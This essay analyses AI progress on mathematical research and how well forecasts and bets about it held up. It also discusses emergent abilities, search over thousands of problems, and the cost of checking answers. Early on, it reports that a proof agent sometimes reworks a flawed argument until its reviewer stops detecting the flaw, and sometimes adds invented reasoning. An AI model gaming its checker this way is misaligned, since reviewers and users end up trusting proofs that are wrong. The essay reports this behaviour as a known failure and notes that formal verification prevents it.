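Error correction can have the same effect as a better model. If a reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten and the model repairs them, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of getting the 100-step proof right rises from 37% to 90%. If the reviewer catches only half the mistakes, the chance rises to 61%.

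*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google agent that scored 48% on the original Tier 4, with 23 correct answers out of 48. The agent splits a problem between parallel lines of work, and reviewer agents examine each report. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19% in Epoch's usual test. The system built around the model added about 1.4 logits without any new training.

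The agent's results can't be credited to review alone, because it also had its own tools and up to 48 hours per problem, and it probably cost more to run than the systems Epoch had tested before. But the reviewers clearly helped on a combinatorics problem in Google's internal tests. They pointed out several logical errors, similar to ones that simpler systems made on the same problem, and the agent eventually corrected them.

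Review by language models can also make a proof worse. Zheng and colleagues report that an agent that cannot repair a flaw in its proof sometimes revises the argument until the reviewer no longer detects the flaw. In other cases the agent and reviewer never agree, and each round of revision adds more invented reasoning. Checking the proof in Lean prevents the first failure.

### Searching thousands of problems

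A system with a 1% success rate would probably fail on any single problem, but a company that gives it 1,000 problems can expect about ten successes, and may announce all ten. Google DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems produced apparently new solutions to 0.7% of those attempted. At that rate, a list of 4,000 problems would have produced about 28.

The success curve also makes the number of solved problems grow exponentially while most problems are still too hard. Suppose there are 4,000 equally difficult problems and a system whose ability starts 8 units below their difficulty. As its ability rises one unit at a time to 2 units below, the number of problems it can solve goes from 1 to 4, 10, 27, 72, 190 and 477. The last step adds more solved problems than all the earlier steps combined, though each step adds the same amount of ability.

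OpenAI's October release fits this pattern. A rise from 0.7% to 9% is a gain of about 2.7 units, which would take roughly seven months at the rate OpenAI's models improved on Tier 4 between October and April (0.4 units a month). The comparison is loose, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI used different problems and OpenAI counted some partial progress. Still, the number of results in October is not enough alone to show that there was a jump.

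Neglect explained many of the Erdős results, and it also makes a large search productive. Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in January that basically all problems are short of attention, since perhaps ten people understand the words in any given one. He thought some of these problems might not be very difficult, only untried. He expected models to reduce the effort of "trying the first dumb thing you would think of", which would be valuable even if the models were not especially capable. A system that makes that first attempt on thousands of problems will find the easy ones all at once.

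### Buying more attempts

A developer can also try the same problem repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one proof and 100 attempts give 87%.

Those 100 attempts would also produce about 98 wrong proofs, so the extra computation helps only if the good ones are easy to find. Lean can reject all 98 without a person reading them. If the checker is a language model that wrongly approves 5% of bad proofs, the developer ends up with about two good proofs and five bad ones. Better checking can therefore produce a run of publishable results even if the model hasn't changed.

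A lower price has a similar effect. At $10 an attempt, a budget of $300 pays for 30 attempts, which give a 45% chance of success. If the price halves, the same budget pays for 60 attempts, and the chance rises to 70%.

The calculation doesn't hold when every attempt fails for the same reason. A model that lacks a necessary idea may fail a thousand times. Epoch paid for 172 failed attempts on the Erdős problems that Astra never solved. In January, Litt guessed that current models could settle some mildly interesting conjectures with "pass at 1 million", meaning at least one success in a million tries.

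Litt also described a branch of mathematics where this effect is already familiar. When a problem needs a certain amount of calculation, computational number theorists use Moore's Law, the long-run growth in computing power, to predict the year it will be solved. Litt said these predictions were reasonably accurate. The problem goes from open to solved in one day, but only because the price of computation has fallen steadily for years.

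The famous results of 2026 took very different amounts of computation. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took about 4,000 times as many output tokens as Claude's zeta-zero result, so comparing the two is weak evidence of how much the underlying models improved in between.

### Why results arrive in batches

Suppose a company's agents find three results a week and the company publishes every six months. The public sees nothing for 25 weeks, then 78 results in the 26th. OpenAI published ten results on August 1 and 372 groups of results on October 6, and neither date shows when its models became able to find those results.

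Competition brings results even closer together in time, as it did in September, when Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers on fluids and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came out about 12 hours apart.

The first search through a list also finds all the problems that have become solvable since anyone last checked. If ability rises by 0.4 units a month, a second search of OpenAI's 4,000 problems one month after the October release would add about 160 results to the first 372. The press might then report a slowdown, even though the model had improved at the usual rate.

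### Do abilities appear suddenly inside the models?

All these calculations assume that ability itself rises smoothly. Researchers have argued about that since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent and said that nobody could predict them just by extrapolating the smaller models' performance.

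Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo published the best-known reply a year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that all-or-nothing scoring had created the apparent jumps. Errors compound across the digits of a sum as they do across the steps of a long proof. A model that gets each digit right half the time will produce a correct five-digit answer only 3% of the time, but at 90% per digit, it will be correct 59% of the time.

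"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this idea on models from the GPT-3 family, using addition of four-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. Marking whole answers right or wrong made the ability seem to appear suddenly in the larger models. Counting the wrong digits in the same answers showed smooth improvement with size. Larger test sets also helped to detect low success rates, because a model with a true success rate of 0.5% will score zero on a 100-question test about 61% of the time. With enough questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

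Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of those claims used one of two measures, exact match or multiple-choice grade. Both give full marks or none, as FrontierMath does.

Later work only partly supports them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, still show sudden jumps in performance after the measure is changed.

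Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which included school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For two collections of exam questions, this threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Once the loss fell below the threshold, the scores rose gradually rather than all at once.

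Chance also matters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes, with models of the same size differing only in their random starting conditions. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do it and a group that mostly could not, and the split remained visible under a continuous measure. Beyond a minimum size, the share of successful runs rose gradually as the models got larger.

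That combination can mislead anyone who sees only one model of each size. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in four successive generations. A company that trains one model per generation may see the skill missing and then present, even though the odds rose steadily. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the breaks are real in individual models, contrary to the mirage account. They also conclude that the breaks need not happen at a special model size, as the usual account of emergence holds they do.

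Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models, studying ten training runs at each of five model sizes. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different time in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. The model's attention patterns changed at the same time. These patterns determine which earlier words the model uses to predict the next one. When they copied the new patterns into the version of the model saved just before the change, that version gained most of the ability.

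This is good evidence that some abilities do appear suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also concludes that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported cases. However, the largest model in the study by Baherwani and colleagues had only 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the skills were elementary.

A research proof draws on many skills. If models acquire a hundred of them at different times, overall ability can rise smoothly even though they acquire each one suddenly. A jump would require one missing skill to block hundreds of proofs at once. Experiments on small models cannot rule this out, but they give no particular reason to think it happened in 2026.

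### How many years of progress is one step worth?

The research group AI Impacts tests for sudden technological progress by asking how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the latest advance. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and now stands at 800. The earlier trend would have taken 100 years to add those 200 units. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

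The group counts a discontinuity of more than ten years as substantial and one of 100 years or more as large. It requires at least two earlier data points, and it calls a discontinuity robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, produced robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so ordinary trends probably contain fewer.

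Chess programs are the closest precedent for mathematics. Between 1984 and 2018, their best rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. During that period a computer beat the world champion in a match for the first time, which made headlines around the world. The public saw a sudden breakthrough, even though the ratings had been improving steadily.

For mathematics, the result of the test depends on the units. In this table, the Tier 4 rows cover the step from GPT-5.5 to Astra and use the period from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 for the earlier rate. The last row covers the step from GPT-5 to Astra on Epoch's Capabilities Index.

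| Measure | Earlier rate per month | Size of the step | Months of earlier progress | Months that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 4, percentage points | 8.8 | 25 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Tier 4, logits | 0.4 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 5 |
| Capabilities Index, points | 1.25 | 16 | 12.8 | 13 |

Astra is about two months behind the trend when measured in percentage points, about two months ahead when measured in logits, and on trend when measured by the index. All three gaps are far smaller than ten years.

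Tier 4 could not have shown a ten-year jump. Going from 1% to 99% takes 9.2 logits, or 23 months at 0.4 logits a month, so a much larger advance would appear as a perfect score. Ten years is also a strange standard for a record that began in March 2023. A forecaster could use months instead, but would still need a scale with no maximum score.

Mathematical research has no unit comparable to metres for bridges or to chess ratings, which are based on thousands of games. A famous conjecture changes only once, from open to solved, so it supplies no earlier trend. Counts of solved problems depend on who chose the problems and how many they tried. Epoch's grades for its open problems rank a breakthrough above a solid result but do not measure the difference between them.

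Litt argues against using human solving time to measure a problem's difficulty. He told Epoch AI that a professional mathematician might take longer over an olympiad problem than a contestant, who has about an hour and a half and expects a small set of techniques to work. He thinks the best way to judge difficulty may be to look at the finished proof, though he admits this makes it easy for people to change their standards after a problem is solved.

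### What would show a real jump?

A fixed test with several bands of difficulty would be much more informative than another hard test that models soon saturate. Suppose the bands have difficulties of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the first two models have abilities of 0 and 2. The last two columns show the third model's expected scores if its ability rises by another 2 units or if it jumps by 6.

| Band | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3, steady | Model 3, jump |
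|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |
| Medium | 12% | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Hard | 2% | 12% | 50% | 98% |
| Very hard | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 88% |

Under steady progress, the hard band goes from 2% to 12% to 50%, which could be mistaken for a jump by someone looking only at that band. Comparing all four bands makes the difference clear, because steady progress raises them in order, while a jump raises several at once.

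Older models can provide the missing comparison for results that are already public, as long as they did not learn about those results in training and have no web access. OpenAI could give a model from April 2026 a random 1,000 of its 4,000 October problems, with the same prompt, computation and checking. If ability rose by 0.4 units a month, the older model should solve about nine. If it solved none, that would be strong evidence that something changed between April and October. If it solved 60, the search would explain most of October's results. The forecast of nine uses the rate of improvement from Tier 4, so a result of three or 20 would be weak evidence either way.

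The same experiment could test the other explanations. Running the new model with the old budget would show how much the extra computation contributed. Giving the older model's failed proofs partial marks would show whether it had been getting closer to a full proof or had never come near one. To remove the effect of release dates, companies would have to publish the date each result was found and the model version that found it.

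If a model built a theory from nothing to solve a problem, that would be a different kind of evidence. Epoch AI says it would be a significant step forward. It would cross a threshold that most mathematicians care about, but it would be evidence of a jump only if earlier models, given the same problem and budget, had produced nothing resembling the theory.

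## How good were the forecasts, and what should a forecaster infer?

Most of the well-known forecasts about AI in mathematics turned out to be too slow.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Jacob Steinhardt's forecasters: best score on the MATH benchmark will be 12.7% by June 2022 | 50.3% | Far too slow |
| 2021 | The same forecasters: about 52% by June 2025 | Above 90% | Too slow |
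| November 2021 | Paul Christiano: 8% chance of AI gold at the olympiad by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too low |
| November 2021 | Eliezer Yudkowsky: at least 16% for the same event | Gold in July 2025 | Too low, but closer |
| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute's tournament: 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (AI experts) | Gold in July 2025 | Too low |
| March 2023 | Olle Häggström: AI might write a passable PhD thesis within a couple of years | Work worth a thesis chapter in May 2026 | Missed on the strictest reading |
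| 2023 | Terence Tao: a trustworthy AI co-author by 2026 | Useful, but people still check its work | Roughly right |
| March 2025 | Daniel Litt: 3:1 odds against top-journal papers by AI before 2030 | Litt conceded in August 2026 | Probably too slow |
| July 2025 | Litt: a Riemann proof is "obviously not" clearly on the horizon | Proof in November 2026 | Gave no date or probability |
| October 2026 | Tao: maybe 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis | Proof in November 2026 | Far too slow |

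The list probably makes forecasters look worse than they are, because people revisit old predictions after a surprise, while predictions of breakthroughs that never came attract less attention.

### School competitions and the olympiad

Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school competitions, when the best AI score was about 7%. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% just before the first deadline, so AI made almost as much progress in one year as the forecasters had expected in four. Alexander Wei, one of Steinhardt's doctoral students, had predicted a MATH score of 30% for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. That month, he announced OpenAI's gold-medal result at the IMO.

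Two other researchers, Barnett and Besiroglu, made a similar mistake with money at stake. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), they proposed a bet against fast progress. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives the terms as even odds that no more than one of several milestones, including a score above 90% on MATH, would occur before 2026. Both had conceded by the end of 2023. One later wrote that he had not realised past trends already pointed to a loss unless progress slowed a lot.

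The Brier score is a simple way to compare the IMO forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst, and a 50% forecast always gets 0.25.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
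| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |

All four did worse than a 50% forecast would have. One event cannot show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 8% chance should still happen 8% of the time. But the forecasts for MATH and the IMO missed in the same direction, which is some evidence of a shared bias.

Forecasters remained unsure almost until the result was announced. According to a comment on Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the probability jumped to 85% after OpenAI's first reasoning models came out. By the eve of the announcement, traders had lowered it to around 40%.

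### What Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to test

Christiano and Yudkowsky both work on the risks of advanced AI. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, in which weaker systems would change the world before much stronger ones appeared, while Yudkowsky expected a sharp break around human-level intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, who thought AI would transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had.

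Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet. Christiano offered one on economic growth before 2045, but Yudkowsky could have collected only shortly before the catastrophe he feared. A bet on the IMO would be settled sooner. To count, an AI system built before the contest had to win gold within the contest's time limits. Christiano later confirmed that a new model solving problems from an old contest would not count.

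The likelihood ratio is the probability one man gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. It shows how much the result should change an observer's trust in each man.

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 16% | 8% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| AI does not win gold | 84% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

For an observer who trusted both forecasters equally, the gold medal moves the odds from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor, raising his share from 50% to 67%. An observer who began with 20% on Yudkowsky would move to 33%. The medal is stronger evidence against the superforecasters, because Yudkowsky gave it seven times the probability they did.

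Even this small change overstates how strongly the medal supports sudden over gradual progress. The ratio compares two people's guesses, which also depended on how hard they thought olympiad problems were for machines. Christiano admitted that neither of them had thought about it very carefully. If a better-informed observer had given gold a 12% chance under gradual progress and 14% under sudden progress, the medal would raise her probability of sudden progress from 50% to only 54%.

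An early medal does not clearly favour either theory. In an essay he discussed with Yudkowsky, Christiano argues that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because useful AI arrives earlier. A gradualist could therefore see a medal in 2025 as one of many steps. Yudkowsky expected a break later, near human-level intelligence, so a school contest cannot test his prediction.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined in advance by a rule. Under that rule, the hardest problem was Problem 3 in 2024 and Problem 6 in 2025, and no AI system solved either at the contest. He had said beforehand that gold without the hardest problem would change his mind less.

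### A co-author, a thesis and the Riemann hypothesis

Tao's 2023 forecast that AI would become a "trustworthy" co-author was among the best, though whether AI has earned that word is debatable. By March 2026 AI was saving him more time than it wasted, but he still used it mostly where he could check the output quickly. Manifold's *Will Terence Tao publish a Math paper*, a small market on whether he would credit AI with solving a result in a paper before 2028, has already resolved to yes. This supports only part of the forecast, because a paper can credit AI with a result even if its authors had to check every line.

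Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, made his suggestion about a thesis in a panel discussion on March 2, 2023. He writes in *A paradigm shift in mathematics* that at least one professor in the audience found it preposterous and took it to mean a deadline of March 2, 2025, which passed without such a thesis. Häggström says he meant the early end of the range he thought possible, not his best guess. In May 2026 he judged that GPT-5.5 Pro's work for Timothy Gowers came very close to the milestone. That work came 14 months after the strict deadline and was a chapter rather than a whole thesis.

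He then made a bolder forecast, this time as a best guess, that within 6 to 12 months any mathematics PhD student who wanted to could produce a perfectly good thesis in a week or less. That window runs from November 2026 to May 2027. Success for any PhD student is a much stronger condition than one success by a Fields medallist with a well-chosen question.

After the IMO results of July 2025, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on a problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles, but was careful to add that some or all of them might soon be overcome. The proof came 16 months later. Nobody can score his forecast exactly, because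 he denied only that a proof was clearly coming.

Forecasters were still far off just before the proof. The forecast on the website Metaculus was 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Tao suggested 2050 about five weeks before the announcement. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the night before asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more.

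Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later said its biggest error was not asking why someone was posing the question, since the person might have heard that a proof already existed.

An accurate date can also be luck. On July 20 a writer known as Myk published a story in which the hypothesis is settled on November 21, 2026, the day the Lean community certified the proof. In the same story Gödel's theorem is refuted in February 2027, which is impossible because it has been proved.

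### The bet between Litt and Besiroglu

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, one of the two men who lost the earlier bet against fast progress, that AI would not produce top-level papers in number theory by 2030. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt agreed to pay $750 if he lost, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. At those odds, Besiroglu would break even with a 25% chance of winning, so the bet made financial sense for Litt only if he thought the chance was lower.

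The standard was the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals in the field. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, sets out the main terms:

- The best AI models in March 2030 must be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals* published in 2025.
- They must do new research on their own, without detailed mathematical guidance.
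- Each paper may use up to $100,000 of inference compute, with no adjustment for inflation.
- The ability must be repeatable, although a single exceptional result, such as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would also be enough.
- Litt decides who has won.

Litt explained that $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce such a paper. He also said that models might write excellent papers in some parts of number theory and fail in others, and that he would lean towards Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear.

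Traders on Besiroglu's market put the chance at 56% in December 2025 and 63% in April 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes a February 2026 statement in which Litt wrote that he now expected to lose. He said he had misjudged even the existing models, and that the error showed more in the tone of his comments than in their content.

He conceded in early August, more than three and a half years before the deadline, after OpenAI published its ten results. "It still has not happened, but I expect it will happen very soon," he told Be Giant. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models did high-quality work in what he called a fairly small sliver of mathematics. They still lacked many human skills, but their superhuman abilities, such as their breadth of knowledge, could make up for some of the gaps.

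The autumn results strengthen Besiroglu's case but do not settle whether all its terms were met. The Riemann proof was joint work, so it does not clearly meet the autonomy condition. A better candidate is OpenAI's October proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, quoted by thezvi, said it would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. But it was one of the few October results that took more than one prompt, and OpenAI reported only the average computation used for its successes.

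Litt also lost an even-odds bet on the Riemann hypothesis to Matt Schwartz, who bet in December 2024 that a proof would appear by the end of 2026 and won $200. Accepting even odds shows only that Litt thought a proof by then had less than a 50% chance. If he had put the chance at 1%, the bet was excellent even though he lost.

### Forecast a range of problems

Tao's forecast of an AI co-author was nearly right, but his date for the Riemann hypothesis was off by 24 years. A co-author's usefulness depends on thousands of small tasks, so surprises on individual tasks tend to cancel out. When a single theorem will be proved, however, depends on whether a particular idea exists and whether anyone looks in the right place.

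A forecaster can reduce this problem by asking about a list of conjectures. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 29% chance that AI would solve at least one conjecture on a fixed list before 2027. If all 129 were independent and equally likely to be solved, each would need only about a 0.27% chance, because 1 − 0.9973¹²⁹ is about 29%. Someone could therefore think AI very unlikely to solve any particular conjecture and still give it a fair chance of solving at least one.

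Real problems are not independent, because one improved model may solve several. The same 29% could mean a small chance of a model that solves ten of them. A good forecast therefore gives the expected number of successes, with a range, separately for easy, hard and very hard problems. It should also be consistent. The April prices gave a 68% chance of a success before 2032 but a 66% chance before 2033, even though any success before 2032 is also before 2033.

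In April, Manifold's *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems* gave a 51% chance that AI would solve a problem in Epoch AI's highest grade by the end of 2027. The forecast is harder to interpret because the question includes problems Epoch adds later, so the probability also depends on what mathematicians submit.

Forecasters can also react too strongly to a single result. In the week after the Riemann proof, a real-money market on whether anyone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. An update that large requires a likelihood ratio of at least 19, compared with 2 for the IMO medal. thezvi called the move an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

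### Fix the help, the price and the check

People can agree on every fact about the Riemann proof and still disagree about whether "AI proved it". In February 2026, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave 3% to a proof by AI, 20% to a proof by people and AI together, and 75% to no proof. With only 16 traders, the prices are weak evidence, but the 20% was much more accurate than a forecast of 2035. The market also requires peer review and publication in a prestigious journal, so a proof verified in Lean does not yet satisfy it, even though a forecaster interested in ability would count the proof at once.

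The price needs the same care. One trader asked whether Besiroglu's $100,000 limit applies to the successful run alone or to the average cost of getting a success. If each run costs $20,000 and one in ten works, the successful run is under the limit, but a success costs $200,000 on average, so the outcome of the bet depends on which figure counts.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had a similar problem with their bet on AI, which includes a task of turning published proofs into formal ones. Marcus reports that they made the task easier after Litt raised concerns about it. The test would use 20 papers from different areas, whose proofs could rely only on results already in formal libraries or reachable from them in a few extra pages. Without that change, a model could have failed because nobody had formalised the background, which would be weak evidence about its ability.

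### Separate the first success from a reliable one

Besiroglu's bet requires repeatable work, whereas most headlines are about a first success. The success curve gives a rough idea of the time between the two. Going from solving 1% of a set of equally hard problems to solving 50% takes 4.6 units of ability, or nearly a year at the 0.4 units a month estimated earlier from FrontierMath Tier 4. Going from 50% to 95% takes another seven months. The rate may be quite different for research problems, but a forecast should give separate dates for one success, success half the time and success nearly every time.

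Success rates can be measured only if someone reports the failures. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, the company's Noam Brown said it had tried other major problems without success but did not say how many, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. For its October release, OpenAI gave the number of problems it had tried, so outsiders could estimate a success rate. Ten successes out of an unknown number of attempts show that success is possible, but a forecaster needs the number of attempts to estimate how common it is. Totals that pool several systems' successes, as for First Proof's second batch, also overstate what any one system can do.

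### Failure is weak evidence of a ceiling

Brown said in August that OpenAI had not solved any Millennium Prize problems but had not spent much on each attempt. Five weeks later, the company's agents had a proof for Navier–Stokes. Claude's failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic reported the same month, came only about three months before a proof was announced.

How much a forecaster should infer from a model's failure to solve a problem depends on how likely that failure was even if the problem was within the model's reach. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem is within reach, and that if it is, each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success.

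| Failed attempts | 0 | 1 | 10 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is within reach | 50% | 49% | 37% | 4% |

One failed attempt should change a forecast hardly at all, while sixty are strong evidence, but only about the model, budget and prompts used. If the attempts all repeat the same mistake, even sixty may be little more informative than one.

Sometimes nobody had asked an existing model in the right way. OpenAI's August results included the first known group that is not sofic. Soon afterwards, people using ordinary chat windows got two already available models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, to prove that such groups exist. These people already knew that a proof existed, which is itself a hint. Still, the lack of an AI proof in July was poor evidence that those models could not find one.

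### How far does mathematics predict other fields?

Mathematicians and computer programs can check a proof far more conclusively than anyone can check a business plan, a diagnosis or a work of history. So the more AI's success in mathematics came from easy checking, the less a forecaster can infer from it about those fields.

After the August results, the journalist Kevin Roose wrote that almost nobody was considering that models might advance through every discipline as they were advancing through mathematics. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to anything people can definitely test, including better ways of making AI. Wei made a stronger claim about OpenAI's IMO model in 2025: proofs several pages long are hard to verify, and training the model had required going beyond clear-cut, checkable rewards. If such training works for proofs in ordinary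 prose, it might also work for other long arguments that experts have to judge.

However, the standard for a correct proof is unusually firm, even when no program checks it. Specialists may need hours to grade a proof, but they usually agree eventually, and in principle someone can translate it into Lean. Experts on economic policy can disagree for decades after seeing the results, so a model trained on their judgements might learn to please a particular group of experts rather than to be right.

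Cal Newport, a computer scientist, makes a related objection in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. Writing in May about the unit distance result, he compares AI companies to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, because their most impressive results come from the few areas that suit the technology. The later breakthroughs in mathematics were far more impressive, but they came from one of those same areas.

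One earlier prediction, that an AI able to win IMO gold could do anything a person can, has already failed. In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether this would be true. Sanderson expected the medal to be just another benchmark, and Patel concedes in *Grant Sanderson* that Sanderson was right. Patel still thinks that progress in mathematics will show what progress elsewhere looks like. Understanding AI, however, raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

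Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* proposes an order in which other fields might follow pure mathematics. Theoretical computer science comes next because it is also entirely deductive, and it has already had a run of major AI results. Physics is harder because experiments must decide between consistent theories. The article's example of mixed results in physics is an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This failure is weak evidence of a limit, since the Navier–Stokes effort used about 325 times as many tokens.

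The cost of checking explains much of this order. If each candidate answer costs g to generate and c to check, and a fraction p are right, then each correct answer costs about (g + c)/p. The table assumes that g is $10.

| Share of answers that are right | Cost per success if a check costs $1 | Cost per success if a check costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,100 | $1,001,000 |
| 10% | $110 | $100,100 |
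| 50% | $22 | $20,020 |

A system that is right 1% of the time is already useful for proofs that Lean can check. If each check is a laboratory experiment, each success with the same system costs about a million dollars, and even if the system were right 50% of the time, most of the money would go on experiments. Mathematics may therefore be a fair guide to how quickly AI gets better at proposing scientific ideas, but a poor guide to how quickly discoveries follow.

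AI research is somewhere in between. A program can score a new training method automatically, but the test may require an expensive training run, and a higher benchmark score does not guarantee a more useful model. Success in mathematics is therefore some evidence for Yudkowsky's concern about AI that improves AI, but it does not show how fast that would happen.

Software engineering gives a first measurement of how far other fields lag behind mathematics. In September, the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index was 167 for software engineering and 170 for mathematics, a gap of two or three months at the index's overall rate of about 15 points a year. But programs can test code automatically. Before using mathematics to estimate the timing of progress in medicine or policy, a forecaster would need similar scores over time for work that no program can check, graded by experts who do not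 know whether a person or a model produced it.
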